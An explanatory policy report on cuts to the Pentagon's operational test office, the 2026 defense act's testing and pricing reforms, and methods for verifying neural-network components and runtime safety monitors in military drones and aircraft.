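The office has since regained some positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the cuts, lists 45 civilian positions in January 2026. The cyber unit had nine, one fewer than before the memo, but the land warfare unit had five, down from 19.

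Losing the contractors harmed the office beyond the reduction in staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, had supplied the office with analysts and kept its test data. When the contract stopped, the remaining staff lacked proper access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they worked on classified programs.

The reorganization also abolished the deputy directors' senior executive positions. The deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which mattered when they had to tell a service that its test was inadequate. Military Times reports that lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' work in addition to their own.

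### The programs that dropped off the list

The office oversees only the programs on a list it keeps, which includes the largest programs and others that matter greatly to Congress or to combat. According to GAO, the list had between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 it fell from 265 to 173.

That drop of 92 overstates how much oversight the office gave up. Officials told GAO they had removed some programs because testing was complete or the department had cancelled or merged them. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer needed. DOT&E also says it dropped some programs from operational oversight but kept them under live-fire oversight. POGO counts a fall from 251 programs to 152 for operational testing alone. The programs dropped include the Army's new XM7 rifle, which succeeds the M16, the rifle whose failures helped lead to the office's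 creation.

Officials judged that they had seen enough of one weapon after its use in combat. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the bombs guided accurately and worked as intended, and that the office took the program off its list. Combat is the most realistic test, but by the formula above, 14 successes without a failure show only that reliability is at least about 81%, at 95% confidence. Earlier tests add to that evidence, and 81% may be enough for such a weapon.

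The more serious gap is in programs that were never on the list. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a faster purchasing route for prototypes and for weapons that the services can field within a few years. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programs on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programs.

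GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. Staff had more programs to follow, sometimes in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. The evidence that this endangers troops comes largely from interviews with the remaining staff, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find so soon, since the harm would come from faults that nobody had recorded. Workload figures support the staff's account, as the office went from about two programs for each authorized civilian position in fiscal 2024 to nearly four by January 2026.

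The department has not shown how it decided on the cuts. Military Times reports that Congress asked for an account of the cuts' effects within 60 days of passing the 2026 spending law, and that the office had not delivered one by May. The 2026 defense act also requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to do the job. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued in an August letter that the department was not meeting this requirement (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)).

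Outsiders can now see less of what the office finds. On July 30, 2026, its Director, Amy Henninger, moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a restricted network. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). That is a real risk, since AI is good at this kind of compilation. But anyone could copy the old reports for years, and rival intelligence services probably did, so removing them mainly inconveniences the public.

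The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always meant the public to see it too.

### Whether testing causes delay

Studies that looked for delays caused by oversight of operational testing found little effect, which weakens the case for the order. In 2011 the test office reviewed a group of delayed programs and attributed most of the delays to problems with the weapons, many of which testing had exposed, and only a small share to difficulties in carrying out the tests. The office had an interest in that finding, but GAO, which had less of a stake, found in 2015 that the office's disputes with programs had added little to their costs or schedules.

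A December 2025 GAO review found that major programs take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and that programs often blame delays on problems found in testing. But the faults themselves cause these delays, and without testing, the weapons would reach troops on time with the faults still in them.

Toh and Gledhill go further and argue that the lack of testing during development has caused delays, a view they attribute to former acquisition leaders. This is plausible because faults cost more to fix the later engineers find them, but they support it with testimony rather than measurements.

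The F-35 is the best example on the other side. The program's first attempt at a simulator failed and developers had to start again, which delayed the end of operational testing for years. The test itself caused this delay, not a fault in the aircraft. The department kept buying F-35s in the meantime, and some of the faults that the tests later found cost more to fix because so many aircraft already existed.

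These studies also dealt mostly with ships, aircraft and missiles. A six-week operational test adds about 1% to a 12-year program, but for a team that releases software every week, the same test would last six release cycles. The studies are therefore good evidence that testing causes little delay in traditional programs, but weak evidence for software, where the department most wants speed.

### Testing earlier and testing continuously

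Supporters of reform therefore want to change when and how testing happens. Hegseth made the general case in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait five years for a perfect drone have to fight with the old one in the meantime, and test reports do not include that risk.

The test office agrees with much of this. In its annual report, DOT&E calls for "more extreme measures" to reduce, and perhaps eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Operational testers would join a program early, while the design is still cheap to change, and evaluators would use data from every stage, including the contractor's own tests and early use by troops. GAO also wants testers involved earlier and made 13 recommendations for doing so. The department fully accepted seven. By August 2026 it had carried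 out none of them, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren.

Integrated testing can greatly reduce the number of operational flights needed. Suppose the drone has already flown 20 developmental missions without a failure. If those count, nine more successful flights would bring the total to 29 and show 90% reliability. But if the contractor's own pilots flew the 20 missions in good weather with no jamming, those missions are weak evidence of how the drone would perform for a platoon under attack. Testers would then have to rely on the nine operational flights, and nine successes show a reliability of only about 72%. Whoever decides whether the two sets of flights are alike enough to combine can strongly influence the result, which is a reason to give that decision to someone independent.

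Toh and Gledhill want to keep the stages separate for a related reason. Developmental tests are supposed to produce failures, because officials use them to decide whether an idea deserves more money. If the same trials also decide whether a weapon is fit for combat, a program has a motive to avoid difficult trials. They raised this objection to an early version of the alternative testing pathway that Congress later took up. A program could partly address this objection by sharing the data and test ranges but leaving the final judgment to people outside the program.

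Schmidt and Guertin try to keep testing independent while matching the speed of software development. They would run regression tests in the same kind of automated pipeline that continuous authorization relies on. Troops would try each new version in a limited release that the developers could withdraw quickly. By the time the drone reached the whole Army, it would have gone through dozens of small trials with real users instead of one large trial at the end.

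They would also invest in *digital twins*, detailed computer models of weapons that engineers update with data from the real ones. Testers could fly thousands of virtual missions overnight and link models of an Army missile battery and an Air Force command system to see whether they work together. AI tools could write test cases and pick out odd results for people to examine.

This would only partly solve the problem of needing so many missions. Testers could easily run 2,995 virtual missions, but those would measure the model's reliability. If the model underestimates jamming, every virtual mission shares that error, so the missions are not the independent trials that the formula requires. Testers can find such an error only by comparing the model with real flights, which remain scarce. A good twin is still useful because testers can use it to search for the conditions most likely to cause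 a failure, then test those conditions in real flights.

Schmidt and Guertin accept most of this. They consider current tools for automating operational tests close to prototypes, and warn against replacing experienced testers before the tools are ready. They cite the F-35 simulator as a success, since it can now run combat scenarios too dangerous or costly for an open range, but also as a warning about how long it takes to build a trustworthy model. Similarly, tests that rest on simulation alone already do not count under the law.

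As former Directors, they can be expected to defend the office, but their argument for it does not depend on slowing anything down. Troops given a drone that nobody has tested properly will use it cautiously or not at all, so an honest test report can speed up its adoption. The same applies to AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that operators avoid systems they do not trust, and that the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

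Schmidt and Guertin want Congress to require every program to set aside time and money for operational testing, even when that delays the first fielding. Their other proposals would make testing faster.

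## What Congress changed in the 2026 defense act, and the arguments for and against

Toh and Gledhill, and EFF after them, criticized a Senate bill that Congress rewrote before it became law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the Senate passed that bill by 77 votes to 20 on October 9, 2025, the day Toh and Gledhill published their criticism. The House had passed a different bill a month earlier. The chambers held no formal conference to reconcile the two, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Instead, leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise, which came out on December 8 and passed the House two days later.

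The table compares the provisions that matter most for evidence as they appear in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) and in the act.

| Subject | Senate bill | Enacted act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Section 805: a flexible pathway for new software programs | Section 218: a pathway for some software and other fast-moving programs | Enacted, changed |
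| Certified cost and pricing data | Section 839: threshold rises from $2 million to $10 million | Section 1804: threshold rises to $10 million | Enacted |
| Cost rules for nontraditional contractors | Section 823: exemption from ten requirements | Section 1826: exemption from the same ten, with waivers | Enacted, changed |
| Treating nontraditional contractors' products as commercial | Section 824: mandatory unless an official waives it | No counterpart | Apparently dropped |
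| Production without a prototype stage | Section 827: possible in exceptional circumstances | No counterpart, but section 1823 widens another route | Apparently dropped |

### The alternative testing pathway

The Senate Armed Services Committee presented section 805 as a testing pathway for software. A program could use it only if it was on the software acquisition pathway, had started after the act became law, and had been designated by the Secretary of Defense. A new program to write the drone's flight software could have qualified, but a new tank program could not.

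The Senate would have exempted these programs from several requirements:

- They would not have needed a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that sets out all of a program's testing and that the test office approves for programs it oversees.
- They could have skipped test events tied to fixed milestones, including the initial operational test that the U.S. Code's *10 U.S.C. § 4171* requires before a major program leaves low-rate production.
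- The Secretary could have lifted any other test paperwork or approval that he found inconsistent with fast, repeated releases.

In return, the service's own testers would have had to write and carry out a single strategy, with one set of objectives for both developmental and operational testing. They would also have needed a plan for collecting raw data from tests and field use. The government would have owned all the data.

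Toh and Gledhill objected that the pathway would rely substantially on industry to test its own products. This slightly overstates industry's role, because the bill put the services in charge of designing and running the tests. But contractors' results would also have counted, and the services had to have a process for validating them independently only "if needed". The bill did not specify who would decide when that was. If the drone's contractor submitted 200 correct geofence results, all from requests within 50 kilometres of the base, nobody would see a need to check them, and the fault that begins at 65,536 metres would stay hidden.

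They also feared that combining the two kinds of testing would make failures harder to interpret. If the drone misses eight targets out of 20 in a combined trial, the camera may be unsuited to finding targets, or the latest software may have a fault that an engineer could fix in an afternoon. The program's managers need to know which, but that is hard to tell when jamming and tired soldiers also affect the results. This is a good reason to keep some controlled tests, which the single strategy would have permitted but not required.

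The test office would have kept its access to the data and its duty to judge the results, but it would have lost the power to require a particular plan or approve one in advance. It could have criticized plans like the two it refused in fiscal 2025, but it could not have stopped them.

The office's new task would have been to judge whether a program "learns from test results" quickly enough and whether its results were converging on an effective system. This suits software that changes every week, but a few trials can give a false impression of learning. Suppose one version of the drone hits 12 targets out of 20 and the next hits 16. If both versions actually hit 70% of the time, a gain of four or more hits would still occur by chance about one time in nine. To tell learning from chance, the office would need far more trials or the combined results of many versions. It would also need to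 know what level of performance is good enough, which a rising trend does not show. An initial operational test at least requires someone to state a conclusion on a known date.

According to War on the Rocks, Section 218 of the enacted act is broader than the Senate's proposal because it is open to certain fast-moving capabilities as well as software programs. It is unclear from that description how many of the Senate's exemptions survived. The general rule on low-rate production still applies to major programs.

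The wider reach makes the terms of each exemption more important. A team can withdraw a bad software update the next morning, but if a missile's motor proves weak after the factory has built 500, the Army has to repair or scrap them all. The argument for lighter testing depends mostly on mistakes being easy to correct, so the Secretary would have good reason to designate hardware sparingly.

### Price data and what a buyer can ask to see

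The cost and pricing data that contractors must certify include labor hours, supplier invoices and recent sales of similar products. The department can get money back if a contractor knowingly certified bad data.

These records can also show how much checking the contractor plans to do. If its quote for the drone's flight software lists 9,000 hours of programming and 200 hours of testing, the program office can object before programming starts. A quote without this breakdown would give the office only a price.

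When Congress created the requirement in 1962, it applied to contracts above $100,000, which is a little over $1 million today after adjusting for consumer prices. The threshold had already reached $2.5 million before section 1804 raised it to $10 million for contracts signed after June 30, 2026. Inflation therefore explains only a small part of the increase. Toh and Gledhill had wanted Congress to cut the threshold to $750,000.

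The threshold no longer matters for nontraditional contractors, because section 1826 exempts their products from the requirement for certified data at any price. It also exempts them from the rules on which costs contractors may charge the government and from requirements for their accounting, estimating and purchasing systems.

The table shows what a department buyer can require when there is only one bidder.

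| Contract | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million of custom software from a traditional contractor | Certified data | No certified data |
| $30 million of custom software from a traditional contractor | Certified data | Certified data |
| $30 million of custom software from a nontraditional contractor | Certified data | No certified data, unless an official waives the exemption |
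| $30 million of software classed as commercial | No certified data | No certified data |

A company of any size counts as "nontraditional" if, for at least a year, it has not held a defense contract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules for how contractors record and divide up their costs. Toh and Gledhill thought that Microsoft and Anduril, a large maker of autonomous weapons, might qualify. Another section of the act raises the amount of business that triggers full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, so more companies will qualify.

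The Senate's version of the exemption had no waiver, but under the act the head of a contracting office can restore some or all of the requirements in writing, and the Secretary must then notify Congress within 60 days. Crowell & Moring expect few officials to use this power. Greenberg Traurig raise a problem with contracts that pay whatever the work costs. If the rules on allowable costs do not apply, it is unclear what an auditor should check the bills against.

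The critics have good evidence that sellers overcharge when buyers cannot see their costs. TransDigm, a supplier of spare parts, kept 95% of its military contracts below the threshold for certified cost data between January 2017 and June 2019, and the department's inspector general found $20.8 million in excess profits. Boeing charged the Air Force more than 80 times the commercial price for a soap dispenser. But these cases involve spare parts, and many of the contracts were too small to need certified data even under the old threshold, so they don't show how much the department will lose on contracts between $2.5 million and $10 million.

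Contractors argue that under the requirement they must put figures on things that are hard to price, such as training and software development. Toh and Gledhill answer that companies already track these costs and can charge the government for the work of reporting them. Industry also complains that the requirement slows purchases, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's 2022 finding that the vast majority of the department's contracts did not require certified data. The requirement may still deter a software company that has never kept its books the government's way, and the exemption for nontraditional contractors addresses that problem. That argument is much weaker for a company as large as Microsoft.

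### What "commercial" means for the evidence

The department can class a product as commercial if it is "of a type" that the public or businesses customarily use, even if nobody outside the military buys that particular version. The Army's licenses for Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing drone and satellite images, are classed as commercial, as are the underwater drones that Anduril supplies to the Navy.

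The original reasoning was sound. If thousands of companies buy the same program at a published price, the market has already tested the price, and users have tested the program to some extent by finding its faults. A version rebuilt to handle classified data or carry weapons has had neither test. If the drone's geofence came from a popular delivery-drone program, its commercial record would be useful evidence about flights of a few kilometres but almost no evidence about requests beyond 65 kilometres.

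Commercial status also affects what the department can demand from subcontractors. Suppose the drone's manufacturer buys the geofence from a small software firm as a commercial product, and the department wants the firm's source code and test results. Under section 1824, the department may require a clause in a commercial subcontract only if the clause is on a published list or an exception applies. It can still ask for the material or pay extra for it. If the usual commercial license is not enough for software and data that the department needs to maintain major systems, the act directs it to negotiate a special license.

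This may conflict with the department's September 2026 instruction on software, which requires evidence about the components and security of both commercial and custom products. Officials could avoid this by adding those requirements to the list. If they do not, a supplier has a legal argument for refusing to provide the evidence.

The Senate's section 824 would have gone further. Under the existing rule, officials "may" treat nontraditional contractors' products as commercial. The Senate wanted to change "may" to "shall", unless a senior official justified an exception. Congress seems to have dropped that change. The official list of code sections cited in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) includes the sections on either side of the one the Senate wanted to amend, but not that section itself. Officials therefore still appear to have a choice.

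Congress made custom products harder to buy. Under section 1822, a program may not buy one until the head of the agency has determined that market research found no suitable commercial product. The program manager must also explain the decision in a memo signed by a more senior official. Buyers have the most power to specify tests and ask for source code when they buy custom software, so the extra paperwork falls on the purchases that can come with the most evidence about the software. A buyer who chooses a commercial product for a good reason, such as years of reliable use, loses little.

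### Production without a prototype, and the Army's headset

An *other transaction agreement* is a contract-like agreement exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, including those on certified pricing data and competition. In the 1990s Congress let the department's research agency use such agreements to work with companies that avoided government contracts. Congress later let the whole department use them and allowed successful prototypes to go into production without full competition. Awards grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024.

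Section 827 of the Senate bill would have allowed production agreements with no prototype stage, with or without competition. Toh and Gledhill called this a sweeping expansion that would let the military go straight to large-scale production. The bill limited such agreements to technology that needed no further development and had already been demonstrated "in a relevant environment", and it required an acquisition executive to certify in writing that exceptional circumstances justified the purchase.

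The demonstration requirement is the weak point. On the department's usual scale of technical maturity, a relevant environment can be a laboratory that simulates the conditions of use, while an operational environment is close to the real conditions. A drone that found its targets on a test range could arguably have met the condition without ever being tested against jamming.

The same section would have let the department tell Congress about its largest prototype agreements when it signed them rather than 30 days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's review of the act's main purchasing provisions describes no power to skip the prototype stage. Section 1823 instead makes it easier to give a company a production contract without a new competition, as long as the company won the original award competitively. That route used to cover only "innovative" commercial products, but now covers all commercial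 products and other items that already exist.

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), shows that a prototype stage doesn't help much if nobody decides what the prototype must achieve. In 2022 the inspector general warned that, without setting minimum levels of user acceptance, the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a headset that soldiers "may not want to use or use as intended". That year Representative Robert Wittman disclosed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment.

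The Army could have set a standard before the trials, for example that at least 80% of soldiers would choose to wear the headset on a night patrol and no more than 5% would feel sick. A standard set afterwards is much weaker, because the program can usually find some measure that seems to favor the headset even if it is no better than the soldiers' old equipment. If testers compare the two on 20 measures, such as speed, accuracy and comfort, and the headset is no better on any of them, each comparison still has a 5% chance of seeming to favor it at the usual statistical threshold. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

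The $21.88 billion was the most the Army could have spent. By October 2025 the Army had spent about $1.5 billion, roughly 7% of the maximum, and still had not settled on a design that worked. Anduril was to take over from Microsoft, and Toh and Gledhill complained that the Army had not explained how it would change its testing standards.

The headset case supports the critics on acceptance standards, but it is weaker evidence against flexible agreements themselves. The Army let soldiers try the headset before buying it in bulk, and their complaints reached Congress in time to affect the outcome. Stopping before the bulk purchase probably saved far more money than the prototypes cost. The headset could not honestly have met the Senate's condition that a product need no further development, so the danger of section 827 would have been that an official signed off anyway.

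### The case for speed

The reforms had support from both parties. The Senate Armed Services Committee credited them with removing bureaucracy and legal barriers, and with bringing in more commercial companies and start-ups. House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025) argued that programs take too long to produce anything usable, which raises costs and encourages waste. In a joint statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Reaches Deal on FY26 Defense Bill*, leaders of the two committees called the changes the most significant acquisition reforms in a generation. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate committee, cited the severe threats facing the country, according to GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*.

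These arguments show that the department is slow, which hardly anyone disputes, but not that testing or price data requirements cause the delay. Past reviews found that the test office caused little of it, so repealing testing requirements would save little time. Toh and Gledhill point out that some delays over price data happen because contractors withhold it.

*Software Is Never Done*, the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 study, makes a better argument because it is about software in particular. The board, a panel of outside advisers largely from technology companies and universities, argued that developers learn what users need, and what is broken, mostly by releasing software and watching people use it. A long wait between releases therefore slows learning as well as delivery.

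More frequent releases get fixes to troops sooner. Suppose a soldier reports a fault in the drone's map display at a random point between releases, and the engineers fix it in time for the next one. Troops wait six months on average for the fix with one release a year, but three and a half days with weekly releases. Testing before release cannot shorten that wait, however good it is, because the fault has already got past the tests.

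The calculation applies only to faults that someone notices. Frequent releases help find a confusing display, which annoys every user every day, but they are a poor way to find a rare fault like the geofence overflow.

The board wanted the department to move faster without relying on less evidence. It recommended automated testing and said the department should have the source code of software written for it, so that the department could test the software's security and rebuild it. Later in 2019, Congress acted on the call for speed by ordering the creation of the software acquisition pathway. The 2026 act's preference for commercial products fits less well with the board's advice on source code, since buyers of commercial software usually get a license and a finished program, not the source code.

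### Whether speed and evidence conflict

The National Academies committee went further than the board and held that agility and assurance reinforce each other. Suppose each week's work on the drone has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that gets past the checks. Over 52 weeks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. If better automated checks cut the weekly chance to 0.1%, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. The same checks let the team release without waiting for a long inspection, so spending on them improves both speed and safety.

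Combining a year's work into one release does not by itself remove any faults, but it leaves time for an operational test before troops get the software. A program that moves to weekly releases gives up that time, and its automated checks have to make up for the loss.

Amazon got both from its proven access-control software, but its engineers built the proof before they relied on it. The department's program offices choose their own tools, so they will not all be as well prepared. An office with a good pipeline would probably gain from the new testing pathway. An office that gets the exemption first and plans to build the pipeline later would lose evidence, with nothing to replace it until the pipeline was built.

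The most useful condition on the pathway would require a program to demonstrate its automated checks before the Secretary designates the program. Officials could plant known faults in the drone's code, including an overflow, and count how many the pipeline catches. The Senate bill called for automated collection and analysis of test data, but not for this kind of demonstration.

Two other, less-noticed parts of the act affect the quality of evidence. Section 824 of the enacted law, which is unrelated to the Senate's section 824, requires the Secretary to issue guidance by December 2026 on judging bidders by demonstrations and tests of their technology when few of them have done similar work before. This could give the department better evidence before it signs a contract. A new drone company, for example, would have to show its drone flying instead of describing old projects.

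Section 1802 creates *portfolio acquisition executives*, each of whom runs a group of related programs. It also puts those programs' developmental testers under the executive's authority, unless a service Secretary or the Secretary of Defense agrees otherwise in writing. This should speed up testing, because the executive no longer has to wait for testers from another office. But the testers will now work for the person whose programs look bad when a test goes badly. Operational testers are outside this arrangement, so their independence matters more, but the department has cut the staff of the office that oversees them.

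EFF's complaint about price largely holds for the act, even without sections 824 and 827 of the Senate bill. How the act affects effectiveness depends on which programs the Secretary allows onto the new pathway and what they have to do there.

### The bills for fiscal 2027

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, which has been before Congress since June 15, 2026, deals with the alternative testing pathway again in Section 211, six months after the 2026 act created it.

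H.R. 8800, the House bill now in Congress, has a section on the test office's deputy directors, whose senior posts disappeared in the 2025 reorganization. Another section would help programs find places to test. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a central register of test sites across the country, including those of universities and private companies, and regional hubs for using them. If a shortage of test ranges is delaying a program, this would save time without reducing the evidence from testing.

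According to the Congressional Record (2026), the House was debating its bill in late July. Congress was still negotiating the final act in mid-November, so the 2026 provisions remain law for now.

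## Checking components that learn from data

Congress and the department loosened testing and purchasing rules partly to get AI into use sooner, but the usual assurance evidence is weaker for AI than for other software. This is because of AI's *learned components*, the parts whose behavior comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

Suppose the drone gets a camera and a neural network that marks enemy vehicles in its images. The network multiplies the brightness of each pixel by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a score for "enemy vehicle". Engineers train the network by running a program that adjusts the weights until the scores mostly match the labels on thousands of photographs.

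The geofence's specification was one sentence long, but nobody can write such a sentence defining "enemy vehicle" in terms of pixels. *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) contrasts autonomous systems with a traffic light, for which a tester can write down that red must follow yellow. In practice, the labeled photographs serve as the specification. If none of them shows a tank under a camouflage net, the engineers have not specified what the network should do with one.

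Code coverage doesn't help either, because the program that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. A single photograph executes nearly every line of it and reveals almost nothing about the weights. A reviewer can't read the weights like code, because a network can have billions of them, as the National Academies committee points out. The committee adds that a tiny change to the input can change the output greatly, and that an attacker can design a change too small for a person to notice. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained on different data, so keeping the drone's weights secret would not fully protect the drone.

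The test photographs may also look different from the battlefield. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, who helped develop the Maven targeting system, noticed its algorithms getting worse as the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve the algorithms quickly, since the software had a 90-day update cycle. But retraining can change every weight in a network at once. Testers could argue that the geofence repair had no effect on the camera, but they can't similarly argue that desert test results still hold after engineers retrain the network on snow.

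The National Academies committee concluded that assurance practices for ordinary software also apply to software that contains AI. That is right for the code around the neural network, which could still contain an overflow. The network itself needs other methods, and researchers have not applied them much to whole machines. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found 181 papers that used formal methods on autonomous robots and vehicles, and only 31 of them dealt with a learned component.

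### Proving something about a network

Engineers can still prove narrow statements about a network, each saying that the output meets a chosen condition for every input in a chosen region. They might prove that a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions never tells them to carry on when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. For a network that classifies pictures, the statement is usually that no small change to one particular photograph changes the answer.

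A toy network is enough to show how the proof works. Its picture has only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and it calculates:

```
a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
score = b − a
```

A positive score means "tank". Many real networks use the same `max` step, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The picture (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.0, and the engineer wants to know whether the score stays positive if haze changes each pixel a little. The engineer works out the lowest and highest value each quantity could have, instead of trying pictures one by one.

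| Quantity | The picture itself | Each pixel within 0.1 | Each pixel within 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| a | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 |
| b | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| score | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.3 | −0.2 to 1.7 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the score is at least 0.6, so the engineer has proved that every such picture gets the answer "tank". For changes of up to 0.3, the lower bound is −0.2 and the proof fails, even though no such picture fools the network. The lowest score any of them can get is 0.4. The bound is lower because the calculation took x₁ as 0.3 to find the smallest b and as 0.9 to find the largest a, and no single picture has both values.

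The engineer can recover the proof by splitting the region. If x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.9, it is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The score is positive in both halves, so the property holds throughout the region.

Urban and Miné describe abstract interpretation, the general theory behind such ranges, which also underlies the Astrée analyzer for aircraft code. Modern tools for networks use tighter bounds that track how each quantity depends on the inputs, and they can split on the `max` steps as well. Splitting makes large networks take a lot of computation to check, because each `max` step whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases. With 300 such steps, there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases.

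### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, either by proving the property or by finding an input that breaks it. The problems give an idea of the scale:

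| Network | Weights | Inputs that may vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | Five measurements of the aircraft's state | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel of a 32-by-32 photograph, by 1/255 of the brightness range | 200 |
| Larger photograph classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Every pixel of a 32-by-32 photograph | 200 |
| VGG-16, a well-known photograph classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel up to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 |

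The 94% success rate applies to the proposed problems, not to networks in general, because proposers often shrink the problems to a size that the tools can attempt. The vision transformers, for example, were cut to two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test photographs correctly.

The size of the region is also a more serious limit than the number of weights. A change of 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. Another set of problems, about a robot's indoor camera, allows the camera to move about a hundredth of a millimetre. Snow, dust and a new viewing angle change a picture far more than that, and nobody knows how to express "snow" as a range for each pixel.

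Some researchers get around this with a second network that draws pictures from a few numbers. In one set of problems, the numbers include an aircraft's position on the taxiway and its heading, and the tool checks the steering network for every combination of values within set ranges. The result is much closer to what a buyer wants to know. The proof covers only pictures that the drawing network can produce, so someone still has to show that real camera images look like them.

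Engineers can also train a network so that proofs about it succeed more often, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers for a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When the standard-sized classifier was trained to withstand changes of 2/255, it was right 84% of the time, and the tool could prove that it would stay right for 66% of the photographs. For changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. A buyer might reasonably prefer a more accurate network without a proof to one that is right 57% of the time.

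The tools themselves can have bugs. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. The winner had one wrong or incomplete answer. Another tool had 955, which its author attributed partly to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The tools may also assume exact arithmetic when the real network rounds its numbers, the same kind of mismatch that allowed the geofence overflow to go undetected. The organizers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that buyers would have to trust only the checker, as with seL4.

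### Putting a simple program in charge of a complex one

An engineer who cannot prove that a learned component behaves well can surround it with code that is easier to prove correct. In *runtime assurance*, the learned component normally controls the vehicle while a simple monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to leave a safe region. If so, a simple backup controller takes over. The geofence already works this way, and once the overflow is fixed, its proof holds whether a soldier or a neural network makes the request.

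An altitude floor is harder because a falling drone takes time to stop. Say that a learned controller flies the drone, that it must never go below 100 metres, and that the backup controller levels the drone and climbs. If the drone is descending at v metres per second, the backup needs t seconds to take effect and it then slows the descent by c metres per second every second, the drone will lose this much height before it stops descending:

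vt + v²/(2c)

With a delay of half a second and c = 5, the monitor has to switch at these heights:

| Descent speed (metres per second) | Height lost | Switch at |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 metres | 115 metres |
| 20 | 50 metres | 150 metres |
| 40 | 180 metres | 280 metres |

This rule can fail because the formula assumes that the descent speed stays the same during the half-second delay, when the learned controller is still flying the drone and may steepen the dive. If the controller can add 5 metres per second of descent every second, a drone that starts at 20 will reach 22.5 and descend about 61 metres instead of 50, ending 11 metres below the floor. The monitor therefore has to assume the worst command the controller could give. The engineer also has to justify the value of c for a drone with a full load and a weak battery, and allow for altimeter errors.

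The extra margin has a drawback. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that a monitor that switches early keeps interrupting useful flying, while switching late lets the aircraft leave the safe region.

Military jets already use a version of this idea to prevent crashes into the ground, the leading cause of F-16 fatalities. Pilots can lose consciousness or become disoriented in hard turns. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with the terrain, and rolls the wings level and pulls up if a crash is imminent.

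Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. Their software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the backup maneuver began immediately. The aircraft's current state counts as safe if that path breaks no limit and ends in a condition the backup can hold indefinitely, such as level flight. Near the edge of the safe region, the software avoids a sudden switch by mixing the pilot's command with the backup's, raising the backup's share from 0 to 1 as the danger grows.

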